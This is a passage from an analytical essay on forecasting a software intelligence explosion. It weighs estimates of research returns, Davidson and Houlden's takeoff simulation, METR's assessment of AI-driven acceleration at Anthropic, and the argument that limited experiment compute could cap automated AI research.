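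This works only if making the algorithm efficient takes a long time. Byrnes thinks it would be quick, because once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could take the remaining tricks from about 100,000 neuroscience papers. Greenblatt replies that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research.

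They also disagree about whether half of Byrnes's algorithm would be useful. Another participant in the discussion argues that evolution builds things in small steps, each of which has to help, so a brain-like AI should work to some extent with only some of its parts, though one part might supply most of the benefit. Byrnes answers that a partial version might work but would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed by it until it was almost complete.

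Byrnes compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and overtook programs that had relied on human knowledge. Greenblatt thinks the comparison weakens Byrnes's case. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and he estimates that going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. If language models are like the older Go programs, they should also come fairly close to human ability before a new kind of AI replaces them.

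Neither can cite a measurement that would settle how long the algorithm would take to refine. Greenblatt's argument rests on fewer unusual assumptions, since most technologies start out inefficient and researchers already have large data centers on which to try early versions. He gives about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

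### Stating the odds

Greenblatt thinks less extreme jumps are more likely. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden change of method or burst of algorithmic progress will be worth at least two years of overall AI progress. He gives about a 20% chance that this will happen at some point before AI is far beyond human ability. He estimates that two years of progress is perhaps a 400x increase in effective compute.

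Greenblatt's forecast is a good model for other forecasters because it gives a minimum size, a unit and two deadlines. Someone who expects a 10x jump can still agree with it, since 10x is far below his 400x threshold. But he doesn't define "sudden", and he warns that 400x may not mean much for a method with no compute equivalent.

The historical cases give a rough check. Neither the Transformer nor reasoning came close to 400x on arrival, so there has been no such jump in the 14 years since AlexNet. A standard rule for events that have never happened, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of at least one in the next m years at

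m ÷ (n + m + 1)

where n is the number of years without one. With n = 14, the chance is 12% over two years and 17% over three. The rule is generous to jumps because it starts by treating every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. AI Impacts' figures point to something much lower, but for much larger jumps. Rohin Shah has suggested that the chance of a jump near human-level AI could be as low as 5%, partly because researchers have had decades to find the easy ideas. Greenblatt's 10% is within the range that the evidence allows.

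Calendar years are a poor unit if research speeds up. If automated researchers did ten years of ordinary research in one, they would get ten years' worth of chances at a large jump, and the rule would give 40% for that year. Greenblatt's odds reflect the same idea. He thinks a jump is about as likely in the period after full automation, which he expects to last from about six months to a few years, as in all the time before it.

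## Judging whether automated AI research could deliver the gain quickly

Most current forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that AI takes over AI research and finds ordinary improvements, worth perhaps 1.2x or 2x each, so quickly that they multiply to 10x or 100x within months. Seven doublings, for example, make 128x, so these forecasts don't depend on a single large discovery.

Eth and Davidson use the name ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing and refining the answers. They expect that a company with such a system could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so research would speed up at once. Whether it then keeps getting faster depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but each improvement is harder to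 find than the last because researchers pick the easy ones first.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far, both set to 1 when AI takes over. By the definition of r, efficiency doubles r times whenever total effort doubles, so

S = E^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. That is 1.41 times as much if r is 2, and 2.38 times if r is 0.8.

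After each doubling, the same chips can also run twice as many automated researchers. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in the workforce gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

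Suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to 128x | Time to 128x with partly duplicated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 1 | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.5 months | 9.2 months |

The last column accounts for a thousand researchers partly repeating each other's work when they work at once. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the simulation study by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, handles this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The column uses p = 0.5 only as an illustration. A lower p makes both acceleration and deceleration gentler.

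The time to reach a 128x gain changes gradually as r passes 1, falling from about a year at r = 0.8 to about five months at r = 1.2. A forecaster concerned with 100x gains could reasonably be alarmed by either. The starting speed matters at least as much as r. If the first doubling takes a week instead of a month, research with r = 0.8 reaches 128x in 12.5 weeks, slightly sooner than research with r = 2 that starts at the slower pace. A fast start is useless only if r is much lower. At r = 0.4, with a first doubling of one month and no duplicated work, seven doublings would take about 66 years.

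### Training time and the infinite result

With r at 2, the seventh doubling takes less than four days, and the formula fits infinitely many doublings into three and a half months. Something has to prevent this, possibly the time each cycle of improvement takes, which includes training a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study published by Forethought, shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

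Eth and Davidson accept that training each new generation could take months, but point out that more efficient methods can also shorten training. A developer with a 10x gain could train a model as good as the current one in a tenth of the time. But any part of the gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which part of the software progress goes to shortening training, and their main conclusions held.

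### Estimating r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so the estimates come from human research. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that produced it. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Efficiency probably grew faster than the workforce, which puts r above 1.

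Tadepalli compares their range with other published estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision. The right-hand column below shows the time to 128x implied by each estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes one month and no work is duplicated.

| Estimate | Evidence | r | Time to 128x |
|---|---|---|---|
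| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 11 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 6.1 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 5.1 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 4.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 3.2 months |
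| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | 1 to 4 | 2.4 to 7 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates all cover years when experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute.

The choice of efficiency trend matters even more. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 is the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5x) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4x), or 0.92 ÷ 0.86. Replacing 2.5x with 3x gives an r of 1.3, and Ho's best guess of 10x gives 2.7. Counting only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale gives about 0.1. Anyone who quotes an r should therefore be ready to say which trend it uses, because that choice can change the answer from no explosion to a very fast one.

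### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden turned these ideas into a simulation with three main inputs. The first is how much software progress speeds up on the day ASARA arrives. They define ASARA as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. ASARA provides 900 times the labour, so the median estimate already assumes that progress speeds up far less than labour grows.

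The time needed depends heavily on where the initial speed-up falls within their range. At the ordinary rate of 3x a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, so an 8x speed-up gives the one-month first doubling in the example. With r at 1.2, reaching 128x would take about 19 months with a 2x speed-up and about five weeks with a 32x speed-up.

The next input is r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence downwards because compute for experiments would be limited, and upwards because automated researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous. The last input is the distance from ASARA to the limits of software, beyond which no better method exists. They estimate this distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

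*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports these odds, all of them conditional on full automation:

| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden treat a year of overall progress as a tenfold rise in effective compute, so a 100x gain equals two years of progress and a 1,000x gain equals three. On their model, a 100x gain is more likely than not to arrive within a year of full automation, and has at least a 40% chance of arriving within four months. This strongly supports the assumption behind fast-takeoff forecasts, provided that AI does all of the research and nobody pauses it for safety or legal checks. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they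 don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They have more confidence in the broader finding that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a major change of paradigm.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Davidson and Houlden base their figure of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude on a comparison with the human brain. They suppose that a developer uses 10²⁸ FLOP to train ASARA, and estimate that training could become about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as efficient before it matched human learning. The other 2 to 12 orders of magnitude come from guesses about how much better than a person a machine could learn, given better data and better learning algorithms. They call this part "a massive remaining uncertainty".

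Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) explains that James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts one argument for a very high ceiling. The argument applies the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The rule implies that a human brain is far too large for the few decades of experience it gets, and that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. DeepMind derived the rule from language models trained on text, so using it to design a brain is a very large extrapolation.

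The ceiling affects even a gain of 100x, which is only two orders of magnitude, because the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r every time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way there, counted in orders of magnitude. Acceleration therefore ends after a gain of just 10x if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude, and after about 460x if it is 16. Progress continues after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the one-month example, the lower ceiling lengthens the time to 128x from five months to about six, so doubts about the ceiling matter much more for million-fold forecasts than for hundredfold ones.

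### Tadepalli's two conditions

The model so far treats all AI labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. It tracks *capability*, the share of the tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

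Sustained acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the long-run pace. If only efficiency improves, AI gets faster at the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest. For example, a lab whose AI writes code instantly still has to wait for a person to decide which experiments are worth running. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

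The model gives each its own version of r. For efficiency, this is the 1.07 already described, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the formula is

r_C = (k × s × g_h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 a year on a log scale. The share of that growth that came from software, s, is about 0.46. The number k determines how much more work AI can automate as it completes longer tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The number σ describes how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. The growth rate of research effort, g_R, is still 0.86.

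The result is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, doubling the total research effort shrinks the share of work that needs people by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling those people impose on research about elevenfold, when twofold would be enough.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
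| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations. This finding is more robust than the 49%, which Tadepalli says is not the probability of an explosion, because it doesn't depend on exactly where either number falls relative to 1. It also explains why the efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the growth of research effort accounts for 11% and the growth in task length for almost none. A reliable measurement of how quickly the best models are getting cheaper to run should therefore change a forecast more than a new record on long tasks, though such records usually get far more attention.

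The estimate of capability is less certain than it looks. The value of k comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and real AI research may contain more long, vague projects than the suite does. The data on efficiency and on staff also cover different years. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, and the model never reaches full automation because some human work always remains. The model also does not separately represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which some forecasts of very fast takeoff rely on.

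A central estimate of 1.07 is only just above the threshold. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the baseline case. If 1.07 is right, the acceleration is barely noticeable at first, because each doubling takes only 4% less time than the one before.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies have now automated enough research for outsiders to look directly for a speed-up. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

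METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

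Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR offers two readings of that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, while the internal ones make that reading untenable. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

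Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

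Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already passed that threshold.

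The speed-up surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### From 2x progress to 10x researchers

A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by much more than 2x. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, goes through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

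If training compute and software each used to supply half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute three times as much as before to double the overall pace. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra widens this to 2x to 3x, since nobody knows the exact speed-up or how much of it AI caused. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, the labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour has to rise about 10x in total, with a lot of uncertainty. This is like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers.

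Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. The agreement is encouraging but isn't strong confirmation, because both numbers are uncertain. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to earlier evidence that people judge poorly how much AI helps them.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used 2x as the low end of the speed-up from AI that has automated *all* of the research. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic estimated Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that estimate and Cotra's 2x to 3x for software progress are both roughly right, a speed-up of only 2x after full automation now looks too low.

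These figures are much weaker evidence about r. The pace of research can double because people hand more of their work to AI, even if r is below 1 and progress would slow once there was no work left to hand over. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing. Evidence for r above 1 would be a pace that kept rising as the software improved, after accounting for changes in automation and compute. One year of faster progress is too short to show that. Other figures from the companies are even less direct. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, but that measures their use of AI and doesn't show how much more they discover.

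### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the feedback loop is far too weak. He estimates from the best current data that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that AI speeds up progress much less than the impressive figures for its use suggest. AI companies have also needed exponentially more money, chips and people to keep up a steady pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Anyone who expects acceleration because AI is doing a growing share of research is assuming that progress would otherwise have held steady.

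Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is good evidence against that claim, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks, but it doesn't refute the rest of Naam's argument. Naam's figure is much lower than the published estimates of r partly because Naam judges the loop as it currently works, with people still doing much of the research, while r describes a loop in which AI does all of it. The loop could be weak today and strong later if the remaining human work is what holds it back. Naam still expects very rapid progress, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

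### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but he changed his mind in November 2026. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that automated research will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That is about six years of progress, which is between the two sizes of explosion that Davidson and Houlden gave probabilities of 60% and 20%.

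Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a famous open problem in about two years. AI is especially good at problems whose answers a computer can check, and Patel thinks AI research is full of them. For example, a developer can tell whether a new training method works by measuring how well the model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory.

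Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part is choosing what to measure and building the data and test environments, since AI systems learn to exploit a bad measure. Patel answered with a study of training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did, but most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating more of it. Machine-learning researchers do that work without help from experts in other subjects, so AI could do it too. This is a good answer for pre-training but a weaker one for the skills companies now most want to add, such as running a long project well, which have no agreed measure of success.

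Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance of what he calls a "software-only singularity" in the next three years. He describes this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) as something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, gives the same event a chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

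Erdil is the sceptic in that conversation, but his odds aren't low compared with the models' estimates. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year, assuming AI research has already been fully automated. Erdil's figure also has to account for the chance that full automation doesn't happen by 2029. Kokotajlo's odds require both early automation and a much stronger loop than Davidson and Houlden's median. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding improvements over many orders of magnitude while the chips and the data not generated by AI stay roughly fixed.

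## Judging whether limited computing power would hold the gain back

Erdil's doubt about making progress on a fixed stock of chips is widely shared. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disagrees with it but calls it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without using computing power to train a model with it. Once a company is using its chips as well as it can, extra automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. To a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a person, a one-month experiment would feel like a wait of two and a half years. And if each new idea takes more experiments than the last, progress on the same chips will slow.

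### Three uses for the same chips

A developer needs chips for final training runs (training compute), for testing ideas (experiment compute) and for running finished models, including any models that do research. A shortage of training compute limits the gain from methods that only help in large runs. This objection is about experiment compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that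 the companies never released.

Running the automated researchers would be the easy part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as current models.

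Giving them all enough computing power to run tests is much harder. Suppose a million of them shared the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. Each would have $4,500 a year, enough to rent one top-end chip for about three months. That would provide roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for about two of the smallest tests that Reflection AI found informative. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around seven times its 2024 total. If the same share went to research and a million researchers split it equally, each could run about fifteen small tests a year.

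If a company's AI researchers were mostly idle, it would run fewer of them and use the chips for experiments. So far OpenAI has moved the other way. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share itself isn't public, but OpenAI evidently thinks that, at the current split, more AI labour is worth giving up some experiments.

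### The formula behind the argument

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or automated. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labour, and Davidson sets it to 0.5.

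The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is 0, the formula turns into K^α × L^(1−α), known as the Cobb-Douglas function, and extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. With K fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

maximum Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
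|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | No limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0x | 18x | 109x | About 1,000x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | About 6x |
| −1 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x | 2x |

Moving ρ from −0.1 to −0.4 lowers the maximum pace from about 1,000 times today's to about 6 times. The conclusion can therefore depend on a small change in a number that nobody has observed in AI research with anything like that much labour. Current evidence of a speed-up doesn't narrow ρ down much, because with ten times the labour, the paces in all the rows are within a factor of two of one another. Cotra puts software progress at Anthropic at two to three times its old pace, which fits most of the rows.

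Researchers at Epoch AI raised the objection using a ρ of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014), and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace at about 2x to 100x.

A low ceiling still allows some large gains. If efficiency ordinarily improves 3x a year and ideas don't get harder to find, research would reach a 100x gain in about nine months at the 6x ceiling and about seven weeks at the 32x ceiling. A ρ of −0.4 therefore rules out a 100x gain within weeks, but not necessarily within a year.

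### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute at AI companies, instead of using a figure from factories. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1, because labour can then replace compute well enough.

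The method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should respond by using far more compute per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff responded to the ratio of wages to compute prices:

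ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58. At that value the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The idea is that testing a method for a larger model takes a larger experiment. Better algorithms don't raise this number on their own, because they make the experiments and the main training runs more efficient by the same factor. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

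The two results differ because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments too, as they would if they had no substitute for them. The spending can therefore support either conclusion, depending on what researchers need compute for.

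The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on its final training runs, although much of the difference may come from what OpenAI counts as "training". An error in the ratio that is the same every year doesn't bias the results, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

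The more optimistic result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 300x.

The raw-compute version has better data behind it. One argument for the frontier version is that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. Whitfill and Wu have since contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls these findings "inconclusive". Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, likewise judge the evidence to be mixed. On the limited data available, they think a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments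 have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether this is the case.

### Counting compute lowers r

Limited compute could prevent an explosion even if there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill showed this in 2025 by recalculating r with both researchers and experiment compute as inputs.

They used data on OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 onwards. On a log scale, compute grew by about 1.3 a year (3.7x), staff by 0.85 (2.3x) and software efficiency by 1.1 (3x). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending. The research input then grew by

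0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year

and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96. Dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.29.

The estimate of 0.96 for r assumes that compute and labour grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and with ρ at 0, that has a third of the effect of growth in both. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply r by 0.33, which reduces 0.96 to 0.32. The same adjustment lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and their estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42.

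An r of 0.32 would slow progress sharply. If the first doubling of efficiency after automation took a month, the second would take more than four months and the third about nineteen. Efficiency would rise less than sixfold in the first year, and a 10x gain would take more than three years.

The weight of 0.67 on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion put compute's share at 59%, while including equity and a broader set of research costs raises it to about 75%. Across that range, r stays between about 0.2 and 0.4. A faster efficiency trend would raise r, but Ho's best guess of 10x a year would bring it only to 0.66. For r to reach 1, efficiency would have to have been improving about 33-fold a year.

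Other assumptions matter more. A company's spending reflects the importance of compute only if the company divides its money well. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would raise r. The calculation also leaves out the gains from smarter researchers. Davidson and Houlden adjusted their r upwards to include these gains.

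Cunningham and colleagues avoid guessing ρ by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to research productivity. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham's team thinks the survey figure is very likely too high. But it also thinks the gain per point has been rising, so the average over past models could still be below 15% after the current gain has passed it.

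### Replies that rest on data

Davidson argues that the manufacturing estimates provide little evidence about AI research. In many of the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also tend to find values of ρ nearer 0, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days, though that speed is a guess.

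Researchers could also run smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could still have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight top-end chips. This is the best direct evidence that useful ideas can come from small experiments. However, the count gives a minor adjustment as much weight as mixture-of-experts. Among the innovations that did need substantial resources, the requirement also doubled every year. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek has found important new methods with relatively little compute, but that testing whether a method works at large scale still takes a lot.

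Davidson answers the frontier version by arguing that algorithmic progress didn't slow down even though companies could do fewer runs at the largest scale. If the growing number of researchers made up for the loss, then labour was replacing experiments, contrary to the objection. But nobody has counted the experiments. Davidson infers the loss because training runs grew in size much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

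Ryan Greenblatt points out that the formula also seems to fit the past poorly. It treats the two inputs alike, so if scarce compute can make labour nearly worthless, scarce labour can do the same to compute. By Greenblatt's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour grew by three or four. Compute per unit of labour therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. With a ρ of −0.4, companies spending sensibly would have cut their compute spending per dollar of wages to about a fortieth of what it was, and even with a ρ of −0.2, to about a sixth. Instead, they have devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute.

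This is a powerful argument against the simple formula, and Davidson accepted it. He thinks it is weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because if each experiment keeps getting more expensive, companies have to spend more and more on compute just to run as many as before. The spending record therefore counts against a low ρ for raw compute but does not rule one out for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates also differ between these two versions.

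### Replies that rest on judgement

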